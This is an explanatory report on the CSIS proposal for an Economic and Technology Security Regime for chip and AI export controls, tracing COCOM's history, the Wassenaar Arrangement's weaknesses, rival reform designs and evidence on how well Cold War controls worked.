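# The CSIS proposal for a new multilateral export control regime for chips and AI, and its COCOM precedent

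## What was COCOM, and how does the Wassenaar Arrangement that replaced it differ?

In *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (2023), Emily Benson and Catharine Mouradian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, weighed five options for coordinating export controls among the United States and its allies. They argued for a new body, the Economic and Technology Security Regime (ETSR), which would combine export controls with investment screening, supply chain work and coordinated industrial policy. The usual model for such a body is COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies jointly restricted exports to the communist states during the Cold War. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) titled their earlier call for a regime of "techno-democracies" *CoCom's Daughter*. COCOM's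 members dissolved it in 1994 and two years later helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement, a larger and much looser body that still exists. Much of the case for a new regime is that governments could do things together in COCOM that they cannot do in Wassenaar.

### Basic terms

Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Allies disagree more often over licences for dual-use items than over licences for weapons such as tanks. Dual-use items are products and technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, machine tools and advanced chips.

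A country that controls such items alone may lose the sale to a foreign competitor while the buyer gets the goods anyway. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), written for the US Congress, gives this as the main reason to coordinate. Casey calls a regime "multilateral" if any state that meets its conditions may apply to join, and "plurilateral" if it is a closed group whose members have closely related interests. In the current debate, a plurilateral control means one that a small group of producer countries adopts outside the established regimes. On this usage COCOM was plurilateral, although its full name was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls.

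An extraterritorial control is one country's restriction on what firms in other countries may sell. The United States has long had such rules. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) gives the example of a French firm that wanted to resell a licensed American product and had to apply to Washington for a new licence, just as an American exporter would. The foreign direct product rule goes further by extending US licensing to goods that foreign firms make with US technology or software. Washington can also use such rules to get allies to adopt similar controls. When it imposed new licensing requirements on exports to Russia in February 2022, it exempted goods made in countries that adopted substantially similar restrictions, as Casey records.

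### COCOM from 1949 to 1994

Britain and France did much of the early negotiating. In 1949, worried by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, they approached other Western European governments with a list of goods to withhold from the East. American officials were content to let them lead because they thought this made an arrangement more likely to succeed. The governments settled the framework in November 1949, and COCOM began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Membership then stayed at fifteen for three decades. According to Lewis (1990), in *COCOM*, Spain joined in late 1985 and Australia in April 1989. The seventeen members were then every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan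 and Australia.

No treaty bound COCOM's members. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, doubted that anyone had ever put their agreement in writing. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, from the early 1980s, described a "gentleman's agreement" with no charter and no standing in international law. The members also kept the committee's existence secret until 1953, when the US government disclosed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were not doing their share. Several European governments would have struggled to defend an open embargo at home, and it might have brought Soviet retaliation. This reluctance lasted into the late 1970s, when West German officials told the Office that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

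American aid helped hold the early committee together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the East, but it never carried out the threat. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, at about $2.5 billion, exceeded American aid, at $2.0 billion.

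During the Korean War, COCOM's members set up a parallel China Committee, ChinCom, for trade with China and North Korea. They restricted exports to China more severely than exports to the Soviet Union until 1957, when they dropped this "China differential". In 1985, at American prompting, they began to let more capable goods go to China than to the Soviet bloc without full COCOM review.

The embargo as a whole loosened from the mid-1950s, and faster in the 1970s. The CIA analysts wrote that this happened because Soviet industry had learned to make more of the goods itself, members wanted the trade that détente offered, and the number of suppliers outside COCOM had grown. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the election of Ronald Reagan reversed this trend. In January 1982 the members held their first high-level meeting since the 1950s. They held more through the decade and tightened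 some of their licensing and enforcement procedures.

In June 1990, as the Soviet bloc was collapsing, COCOM's members agreed to replace the industrial list with a "core list" and to ease controls on Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland. On 16 November 1993, all seventeen members agreed in The Hague to disband COCOM, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Accounts differ on who pushed for this. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of COCOM*, reports that American officials traced the decision to a meeting between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while a journalist who covered the matter credited German demands. Lipson's own list of causes includes worry about national competitiveness, fear that the controls were holding back market reform in the former communist states, and a sense that the United States dominated the committee.

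### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

COCOM worked from an annex of the American embassy in Paris, with a staff of about twenty. Its delegates drew up three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and dual-use goods. The dual-use list, known as the industrial list, caused most of the disputes. In the 1970s it had three grades. Members agreed not to sell goods on International List I to a communist state without COCOM's permission. They could sell goods on List II up to a set quantity, and goods on List III freely if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. By 1991, members sorted industrial goods mainly by how a licence application would be treated (National Academies, *Finding Common Ground*, 1991). The most sensitive goods were under a general embargo, some others were likely to receive favourable treatment, and those in the lowest grade needed only a national decision.

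The members revised the lists in periodic reviews, including seven between 1954 and 1975. Governments submitted proposals at least four months before a review, others responded with counterproposals, and delegates then negotiated a text in two rounds. COCOM never published the resulting lists. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the number of embargoed items from national lists and private interviews, and the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted their figures. By their estimates, the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. The members cut it from 265 items to 170 between March and August 1954, and to 118 by July 1958. It later grew again and settled at around 150, with 149 items in March 1976.

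These counts are a rough measure of how strict the embargo was, because a new technical description can widen or narrow an entry considerably without changing the total. The US government told Congress in 1978 that most changes in a review only modernised these descriptions.

Every COCOM decision, whether on the lists, the choice of target countries or individual sales, required that no member dissent. A single government could therefore keep a new item off the list or an old item on it.

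A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek a one-time exception. Delegates met weekly to consider these requests, and the Office's figures for the mid-1970s show how they disposed of them:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
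| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

(Elsewhere the same chapter gives 886 approvals for 1977, but only 836 makes the row add up.)

Members rejected about 3 per cent of requests in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases. The United States also used the procedure most, making roughly four in ten requests over these years. Casey, drawing on later scholarship, likewise finds that it applied most often and used the veto most often. The Office thought computers probably explained the heavy American use, since American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. The value of approved computer exceptions rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, well over half the total.

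The low rejection rate probably understates the veto's effect. In 1976, applicants withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that COCOM approved. The figures don't show why, and one or two very large deals may account for the sum, but some applicants presumably withdrew because they expected an objection. Governments also kept awkward cases away from COCOM. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, it went directly to its allies' political leaders.

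Delays could also hurt exporters. COCOM's procedures called for an answer within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension if needed and further weeks if the applicant's government agreed. The United States missed these deadlines more than any other member, and congressional auditors found that some American officials did not know the deadlines existed.

Each member government wrote the agreed controls into its own law and punished its own firms for violations, but COCOM had no penalty for a member that ignored a decision. A government could approve an export that COCOM had refused by declaring a "national interest exception", though members had done so only about a dozen times in the thirty years to 1979. The CIA analysts thought COCOM's greatest weakness was that it relied on exporters to report honestly to their governments and on governments to pass the cases on. Some goods leaked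 through as a result.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

After March 1994, COCOM's former members kept applying the old control lists, each at its own discretion, while they negotiated a successor. Some participants called this period "NoCom". The main difficulty was Russia, which had contracts to sell submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft to Iran. By Lipson's account, the United States wanted in late 1994 to start without Russia. The European governments thought a body without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate, and the United States gave way in June 1995. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke down because Russia objected to the timing of notices about sales that another member had refused. The 33 founding states agreed on the text that July.

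The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names them all. Russia is still a member, as are India, Turkey and South Africa. China has never joined.

The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement, reprinted in the secretariat's *Basic Documents* (2015), lacks almost every feature that gave COCOM its force. It rules out directing the Arrangement "against any state or group of states". In the early years members informally treated Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as countries of concern, but they never named them in the founding documents. The text also makes each licence the "sole responsibility" of the member that grants or refuses it.

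Members do share two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods, and a duty to control everything on them. The dual-use list has nine categories, including computers (Category 4), and marks some entries as sensitive or very sensitive. Members change the lists by consensus, normally at one plenary a year, and each then updates its own law, which can take months. The European Commission updated the EU's list in September 2026 to reflect decisions that Wassenaar and two other regimes had taken in 2025, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Wassenaar kept COCOM's consensus rule, but only for the lists. The rule gives Russia a veto over changes to them, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of COCOM's lessons for controls on China, says Russia has used to obstruct updates.

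Every six months, members report to each other on transfers and refusals of certain dual-use items to destinations outside the Arrangement. If one member refuses a licence, the others can still grant it. For items on the sensitive or very sensitive list only, a member that approves an "essentially identical" sale within three years of another's refusal must notify all the others, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. The founding text requires only this notice after the approval, though Casey describes it as a duty to consult before approving.

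### One computer under both systems

Suppose that in 1977 a West German manufacturer wants to sell a computer on International List I to a Soviet factory. It applies to its own government, which can refuse. If the machine is of American origin, the firm also needs a re-export licence from the US government, which can block the sale before it reaches COCOM. If the West German government supports the sale, it sends an exception request to COCOM in Paris, and the delegates forward it to their capitals. In Washington, officials from five departments, advised by the CIA, review the machine's specifications, the buyer, the stated use, and whether the Soviet Union could get an equivalent elsewhere. They may ask for more time, perhaps repeatedly. An objection from any one of the other fourteen members is enough to defeat the request. The firm then loses the order unless the West German government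 declares a national interest exception and allows the sale, openly breaking with its allies.

Suppose a German firm wants to sell a computer on the Wassenaar list to a customer in China. It applies to the German authorities, who check the list and decide under German and EU law, without seeking other members' approval. If Japan refused an almost identical sale a year earlier and reported the refusal, the German officials may well know of it. They may consult Tokyo, but they can also grant the licence without doing so. If the computer is on the sensitive list, Germany then has up to 60 days to notify the other members. No rule holds up the shipment in the meantime, so the computer may already be running in China when the Japanese government reads the notice. Germany would not have to report a sale to Russia at all, because Russia is a member and the reporting rules cover only sales to countries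 outside the Arrangement.

Japan can protest, but Wassenaar gives it no way to stop the sale. The United States might still be able to stop it if the computer falls under American re-export rules or the foreign direct product rule. That power comes from American law, and US allies have traditionally had no equivalent. In 1991 the National Academies found that no other COCOM member required re-export authorisation of the kind the United States did.

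## What did Benson and Mouradian propose, and why not reform Wassenaar?

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. It acted alone at first, but over the next several months it got Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to agree to similar controls by negotiating with them directly, outside Wassenaar. William Reinsch of CSIS, in *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* (2023), called this a significant victory but warned it would be much harder to repeat for technologies with more producers. Benson and Mouradian's report was one of several attempts, many of them from Washington think tanks, to design a more lasting arrangement.

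### The Economic and Technology Security Regime

In the published summary of their report, Benson and Mouradian point to three pressures on the existing system: growing geopolitical and economic risk, the reorganisation of global supply chains, and the spread of new technologies. They propose the ETSR in response. Its members would coordinate export controls, investment screening, and other trade tools that the summary does not name. In investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of its companies and, in some countries, its own companies' investments abroad. Members would also work together on supply chain problems and align their industrial strategies, meaning the subsidies and other support that governments give to chosen industries.

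One practical reason to handle exports and investment together is that a Chinese firm that cannot import a machine might instead buy a company that makes it, or raise foreign money to develop its own. Kilcrease (2022) had already urged a joint investment and export control regime in testimony to a congressional commission, with a tight group of like-minded allies running it as Wassenaar's successor. Benson and Mouradian went further by adding supply chains and industrial strategy. Wolf and Weinstein had asked whether export controls could make supply chains more resilient at all, or whether only investment controls and incentives for domestic production could. If export controls can't, a body that deals only with exports cannot do much about supply chains.

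The ETSR would cover far more than COCOM did. COCOM dealt only with restrictions, and the rewards for cooperating came from elsewhere. Casey notes that COCOM was one part of a broad American strategy that also included foreign aid and freer trade among allies. In the ETSR, governments would discuss both restrictions and rewards, so an ally whose firms lost Chinese customers could ask for help in the same negotiation.

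The regime's breadth could also make it harder to build. According to CSIS's *Building A Tech Alliance*, a technology alliance may need both positive and defensive goals to win wide support, but these are hard to combine. The hardest issue in joint development is how to share funding and intellectual property among members. Governments that agree on which technologies to keep from China may still compete for the same chip factory.

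Benson and Mouradian favoured a new regime but wrote that "conspicuous drawbacks" stood in the way of a clear best choice. Their summary does not list the five options they weighed or specify the ETSR's membership or how it would make decisions.

### The case against Wassenaar

Americans have criticized Wassenaar almost since it began. In 1999 a House committee on China called for a new COCOM-like agreement, as Casey recounts, and critics replied that one was politically unworkable. In 2001 the Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the multilateral regimes. After the 11 September attacks that year, the US government focused on terrorists and other non-state actors, which Wassenaar was relatively well suited to address, and the criticism faded until around 2020. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said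 a "fifth mechanism" was needed alongside Wassenaar and the regimes for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology.

The most common complaint in the recent debate is about Russia's membership. Reinsch wrote that it had made consensus on anything "virtually impossible". According to the issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security*, Russia has frequently vetoed proposed controls on technologies relevant to its military since 2022, and has reportedly used the information members share to collect intelligence. The German institute SWP wrote in 2023 of a "freeze", which is too strong, because members agreed on changes in 2025 that the EU later copied into its own list. Russia probably blocks the items that matter to it and lets others through. The problem also extends beyond Wassenaar. Wolf and Weinstein point out that Russia belongs to three of the four export control regimes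 and chaired the missile regime in the year it invaded Ukraine.

Casey stresses that because Wassenaar leaves each licensing decision to the member, it has neither advance review nor a "no-undercut" rule, which would forbid a member to grant a licence that another had refused. Shivakumar, Wessner and Tomoshige's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (2023) includes Reinsch's account of a 1990s episode that shows why advance review might matter more. China had launched Project 909 to develop its own chips, and Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers quickly sold it sensitive equipment while US regulators were still discussing American firms' applications. A no-undercut rule would not have stopped those sales, since the United States had not yet refused anything, but COCOM's rule that members approve a sale beforehand could have.

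Shivakumar and colleagues also criticise Wassenaar for having no means of making members comply. They attribute part of this problem to the vagueness of "dual-use", because many harmless-looking products have military applications and governments hesitate to restrict their own exporters on such uncertain grounds. But COCOM could not punish members that disobeyed either, so returning to its design would not by itself fix enforcement.

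Shivakumar and colleagues note that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which all have significant chip industries, are outside the Arrangement. The gap is smaller than it sounds because all three have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's, as Altynay Junusova and Reinsch observe in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024). But they have no say in what goes on the list, and they are not part of the regular exchange of information about sales and refusals.

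Reinsch's other main criticism is that Wassenaar is slow, since its yearly plenary needs long preparation. Junusova and Reinsch say adding a new technology can take up to three years. Stewart (2023), in *Export Controls in an Era of Strategic Competition*, writes that the main regimes largely stagnated during the pandemic because officials had difficulty meeting in person.

People who argue that allies can move faster outside Wassenaar usually cite the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Within months, dozens of governments had adopted similar controls, and their officials had arranged to share information and coordinate enforcement. But Wolf and Weinstein concede that few issues are as clear as one country's invasion of another. The governments probably moved quickly more because they already agreed than because they were free of Wassenaar's procedures. The old regimes could also agree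 on new technology before 2022 when their members wanted to. The first Trump administration got them to control 37 emerging technologies.

Wolf and Weinstein's argument about mandates is harder to answer. Wassenaar's founding text rules out measures against any particular state and forbids members to use the arrangement to impede "bona fide civil transactions". This leaves little room for controls meant to answer China's pursuit of economic dominance in key technologies, the police use of commercial products for repression, or "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. The limits carried over into national law, and until 2022 most American allies could legally control little beyond the items on the regimes' lists. They then changed their laws, but the new powers to target a country applied only to Russia and Belarus. Even without Russia and with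 faster decisions, Wassenaar would still have the wrong mandate for a policy aimed at China.

Any successor to Wassenaar, even a smaller group of friendlier governments, would still have difficulty controlling AI. James Lewis of CSIS writes in *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* that Wassenaar grew from a 1980s approach built around hardware, and that it covered software only when the software went with controlled hardware. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* says that data on AI platforms is particularly hard to control because it is non-physical, often decentralised and publicly available. *Reforming Export Control Regimes* criticises the whole debate for focusing on membership and institutional design at the expense of how regimes operate.

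### "Wassenaar minus one"

The obvious way to reform Wassenaar is to remove Russia. Supporters want to keep the Arrangement's secretariat, structure and, above all, control list. Many governments rely on the list in their own laws, and Junusova and Reinsch warn that dissolving the Arrangement could undermine those laws.

Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, however. All 42 members would have to agree to an expulsion, including Russia, which values its seat as a mark of international status and a way to block proposals that could harm it. Reinsch expected other members to oppose an expulsion too, so the result would be "Wassenaar minus three or four".

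The phrase can also mean going ahead without Russia while leaving it in the Arrangement. In May 2024 EU ministers discussed a European Commission proposal for a legal framework that would let member states adopt controls worked out in the Arrangement even if Russia vetoed them. VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 German and European engineering companies, also wanted members to put proposals into force regardless of a Russian veto.

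This would get around the veto easily, but only for items that every other member supports. India, Turkey and South Africa would still be members, and one member could still approve a sale that another had refused. Junusova and Reinsch describe another option, which is to leave Wassenaar as it is and exempt countries with equivalent controls from some American licensing requirements. The United States began doing this for certain emerging technologies in September 2024.

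### Other designs for a new regime

Wolf and Weinstein proposed a regime of "techno-democracies" to supplement the four existing regimes. Members would control a product if Russia and its allies were blocking the control elsewhere, or if the control served an aim outside the existing regimes' mandates. If a product was too widely available and too useful in civilian life for a general restriction, members would instead control sales to particular buyers or for particular uses.

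To join, a government would need legal power to control unlisted goods and to target specific countries, including China. It would also have to spend considerably more on technical experts and enforcement. In return, members would make licensing much easier for trade among themselves, and most American extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to exports from their territory. The second benefit is a strong incentive, although it is mainly relief from rules that Washington imposed.

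Wolf and Weinstein thought trying to do everything at once would fail. They wanted the allies to first put their existing controls on Russia into a common document, then agree on a charter, and then quickly adopt one new set of controls to show that the regime worked. Their most likely candidate was a shared rule on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes, since several allies already had some version of it. They left other matters open, including who the first members would be and what to borrow from COCOM. They also asked how to tell a legitimate response to China's economic strategy from ordinary protectionism, a question they called critical and difficult.

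Shivakumar and colleagues concentrated on chips. They wanted a coalition that included producers outside Wassenaar, such as Taiwan, and whose members would share information and give advance notice of exports. They stressed the need to consult companies, because foreign firms might otherwise "design out" American parts and take business from American suppliers. They also asked Washington to settle its own list of advanced technologies first. Four years after Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which called for controls on emerging technologies, Washington had still not decided exactly what some of those controls should require.

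Reinsch preferred a series of "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the few countries that make it. Such a group would agree more easily and still include every important producer. Washington had in effect already done this for chip-making tools. Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022) reports that Tobin, a former National Security Council official, also wanted "smaller, more agile" regimes. The approach works best where few countries make the product. Governments would have to run another group for each technology added, and some products are made in many countries.

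A second CSIS report, Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich's *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, studied six fields, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technologies, and proposed a Regime on Critical and Emerging Technologies. According to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies*, members would agree on rules for how people use the technologies and coordinate state investment to avoid duplicating subsidies. Within this larger framework, mini-regimes, one for each technology, would handle export controls. Like the ETSR, this design combines restrictions with industrial policy, but it does not require every member to take part in every control.

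The proposal closest to COCOM came from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which in December 2023 asked the State Department to set up a plurilateral regime of like-minded countries that would mirror COCOM. The committee also wanted Congress to offer "creative incentives" for joining and to give the department more resources to run the regime, as Benson reported in *Assessing the Select Committee's Report on Economic Competition with China*.

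| Proposal | Members | Scope | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSR (Benson and Mouradian) | Allies, not named in the summary | Export controls, investment screening, other trade tools, supply chains, industrial strategy | Not given in the summary |
| "Techno-democracies" (Wolf and Weinstein) | A core group from Europe and the Pacific | Export controls on goods, buyers and uses that the old regimes cannot cover | Left open |
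| Broader chip coalition (Shivakumar and colleagues) | Chip producers, including some outside Wassenaar | China's advanced chip sector | Not given; members would notify exports in advance |
| Regime on Critical and Emerging Technologies (Reinsch and colleagues) | For controls, countries with a large role in each technology | Rules of use, state investment, export controls | Not given |
| Mini-regimes (Reinsch) | The few producers of one technology | One technology each | Consensus |
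| "Wassenaar minus one" | Wassenaar's members without Russia | Wassenaar's lists | Consensus without Russia |
| House Select Committee | Like-minded countries | Technology exports, on COCOM's model | Not spelled out; COCOM's model implies a veto for each member |

Few of these designs specify what happens when one member objects to another's sale. Some analysts doubt that a new institution is worth the trouble. Casey cites the argument that it would add little to what a few governments can already do together about "chokepoint" technologies, which are available from very few suppliers.

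### Lewis's conditions

Lewis based his requirements on experience creating earlier regimes. He argued that partners must begin with a problem they share. In his view, preserving American technological dominance is not such a problem, and not everyone in Europe and Asia wants to separate China from the world economy. He thought a better case would rest on China's predatory trade practices, theft of intellectual property and coercion of other countries. Wolf and Weinstein's mandate opens with China's pursuit of economic dominance. To meet Lewis's requirement, governments that worry as much about losing trade would have to see that pursuit as a shared problem.

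Lewis also asked for new ideas about what to control. Older controls used performance thresholds, which block the most capable version of a product and let lesser ones through. Governments that want to cut China off more broadly need a different principle, as well as better ways to handle software and research. He thought the 1980s slogan "higher walls around fewer goods" was a poor foundation for new controls.

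Much of his advice is about diplomacy. The American president should announce the initiative, ideally through the G7, and a white paper proposing its membership, meetings and scope should follow immediately. The State Department should lead, because other countries rely on their economic ministries, do not share the Pentagon's outlook, and saw the Commerce Department as too close to business. The United States should also share the leading roles, as it did in the Wassenaar talks, where a Dutch official chaired the plenary, a Norwegian the group on guidelines and a German the group on lists, even though everyone knew the initiative was American.

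Lewis wanted a small membership of states that make the technologies and share political principles, with companies kept out of the negotiations. He also wanted the regime linked in some way to a wider and more positive security agenda. Wassenaar had benefited from being part of the West's opening to Russia after the Cold War. The ETSR's industrial and supply chain work might provide such a link today, if its breadth did not slow the talks too much.

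Lewis said bluntly that countries would not sign a binding agreement or give the United States a COCOM-style veto. He recommended the approach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which began with a few members and relies on a political agreement, shared norms and a common list. If he is right, the Select Committee's plan to mirror COCOM would fail to reproduce the veto, which was COCOM's central feature and greatest strength.

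Lewis thought that governments could reach agreement before January 2025 if they had the right strategy and negotiators, but they did not reach one. Reinsch had supported the effort in *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge* but told Estevez to expect "a long slog", because cutting off selected exports to China would cost far more than doing the same to Russia, and China was better able and more willing to retaliate.

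## How well did COCOM work, and would its design work against China?

Proposals to revive COCOM assume that it worked. American officials tried to check this, mostly by estimating how many years the Soviet Union lagged in electronics. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, wrote in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, according to Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later, and attributed most of the Soviet advance to Western equipment.

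For both estimates to be right, the lead would have had to collapse within about three years and then recover slightly, so Mountain and the Pentagon were probably measuring different things. Other assessments varied widely by product. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at at least three years in computer memory and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. A US intelligence estimate from about 1983, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet technology for future weapons about five years behind the West's overall, but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

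### What the Soviet Union got anyway

The Pentagon report described two Soviet programmes for acquiring Western technology. In one, the commission that oversaw weapons production relied mainly on the intelligence services to get blueprints and single samples for its engineers to copy. In the other, the trade ministry and the same services bought factory equipment in bulk, often through dummy firms and hired middlemen. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of it subject to Western export controls. Before 1980 it also legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, and it kept buying through intermediaries after Western governments restricted the sales.

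John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that the Soviet Union had obtained some 75 per cent of its militarily significant Western technology through intelligence services. The figure included material the services had gathered openly. It is a share of what the Soviet Union obtained, so it doesn't measure how much technology COCOM kept out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* gives a similar share, about 70 per cent of the most significant items, and notes that these included classified weapon components. Protecting those components was a job more for counter-intelligence than for COCOM.

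The Soviet economy would have lagged behind the West even without an embargo. Factory managers had to meet quotas, so a new process was mostly a risk to them. The armed forces had priority in getting the best engineers, but little of their technology spread to civilian industry. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western firms had moved on. The economist Philip Hanson found that managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands and how many turns to make. Even the Pentagon report, which argued for better protection of Western technology, attributed the Soviet Union's continuing dependence on the West to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy and secrecy.

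COCOM's effect is hard to isolate because we can't observe how the Soviet Union would have developed without the embargo. Soviet difficulty in building on imported technology may also have made the embargo more effective, since a country with that problem has to buy each new generation from its suppliers, who can refuse each time. Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them, and the evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

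### Toshiba and Kongsberg

COCOM's best-known failure began when John Walker's spy ring warned the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, according to Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. Soviet buyers then looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, agreed to supply the computers that would guide the machines.

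King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Toshiba Machine agreed in 1981 to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg supplied the computers for them. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, moving along nine axes at once. COCOM's members had agreed not to sell the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electric utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for simpler machinery. The ministry's inspectors did not question the licence or notice that a different machine had left the country. All four machines went to a Leningrad shipyard. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling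 machines, for another $10.7 million.

On paper the first machines were within COCOM's limits, so neither government had a reason to request an exception, which other members could have vetoed. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in breach of the same rules. Toshiba later argued that the Soviets already had the technology from France, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology* reported.

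Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened in December 1985 to expose it unless someone paid him, and eventually wrote to COCOM. Pentagon officials said instead that they had worked it out from clues. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

Nobody established how much harm the machines did. One Pentagon official thought the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to regain its advantage, while King's College London reports allegations ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials first believed that the nine-axis machines had cut the submarine propellers, but later decided that the five-axis ones had. Wrubel writes that Soviet engineers had also made advances in submarines on their own.

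Japanese law on such sales was weak. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the sale. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had already passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and moved to lengthen prison terms for such offences. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. In 1988 Congress imposed a three-year ban on imports from the companies responsible.

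### The gas pipeline

In the early 1980s, several Western European governments were working with the Soviet Union on a pipeline to bring them Soviet gas, and the United States objected. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to foreign firms that used American technology. To comply, European companies would have had to break contracts they had signed to supply the pipeline.

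The allies said this violated international law and threatened to retaliate. Margaret Thatcher, whose government was already facing high unemployment, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister said the decision might mark the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and deliver. By Lind and Mastanduno's account, the Soviet Union was almost unaffected. President Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

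In this case the United States had bypassed COCOM, whose other members had long resisted American attempts to use it to punish Soviet behaviour rather than to deny the Soviet Union military technology. COCOM had worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the United States mostly deferred to its allies' preference for a narrow embargo. The crisis is therefore better evidence against extraterritorial sanctions than against a joint committee.

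### Why China is a harder target

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from the Cold War that export controls expand, targets evade them and allies quarrel over them. They expect these problems to be worse with China.

The evidence cited that export controls expand over time is mostly about the United States. The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence" policy, meaning strict controls on a few technologies. But in October 2023 it extended its licensing rules to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI systems need. COCOM is weaker evidence, because its control list shrank after the Korean War. American officials often wanted a longer list, and in the 1980s the Pentagon fought to keep controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. But any other member could block an addition. A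 new regime with a consensus rule might therefore restrain the United States better than its current bilateral deals with allies.

The argument about evasion is stronger. Chinese buyers use shell companies, which American officials say take only days to set up, and AI chips are small enough that several fit in a shoebox. Unlike Soviet factories, Chinese firms have also been good at learning from what they obtain. When the chipmaker SMIC could not buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, it bought more of the previous generation, known as DUV, and used them to make chips that American officials had not expected. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary in *Foreign Policy in Focus*, cites a February 2026 analysis that found China's own toolmakers far more mature than seemed plausible a few years earlier.

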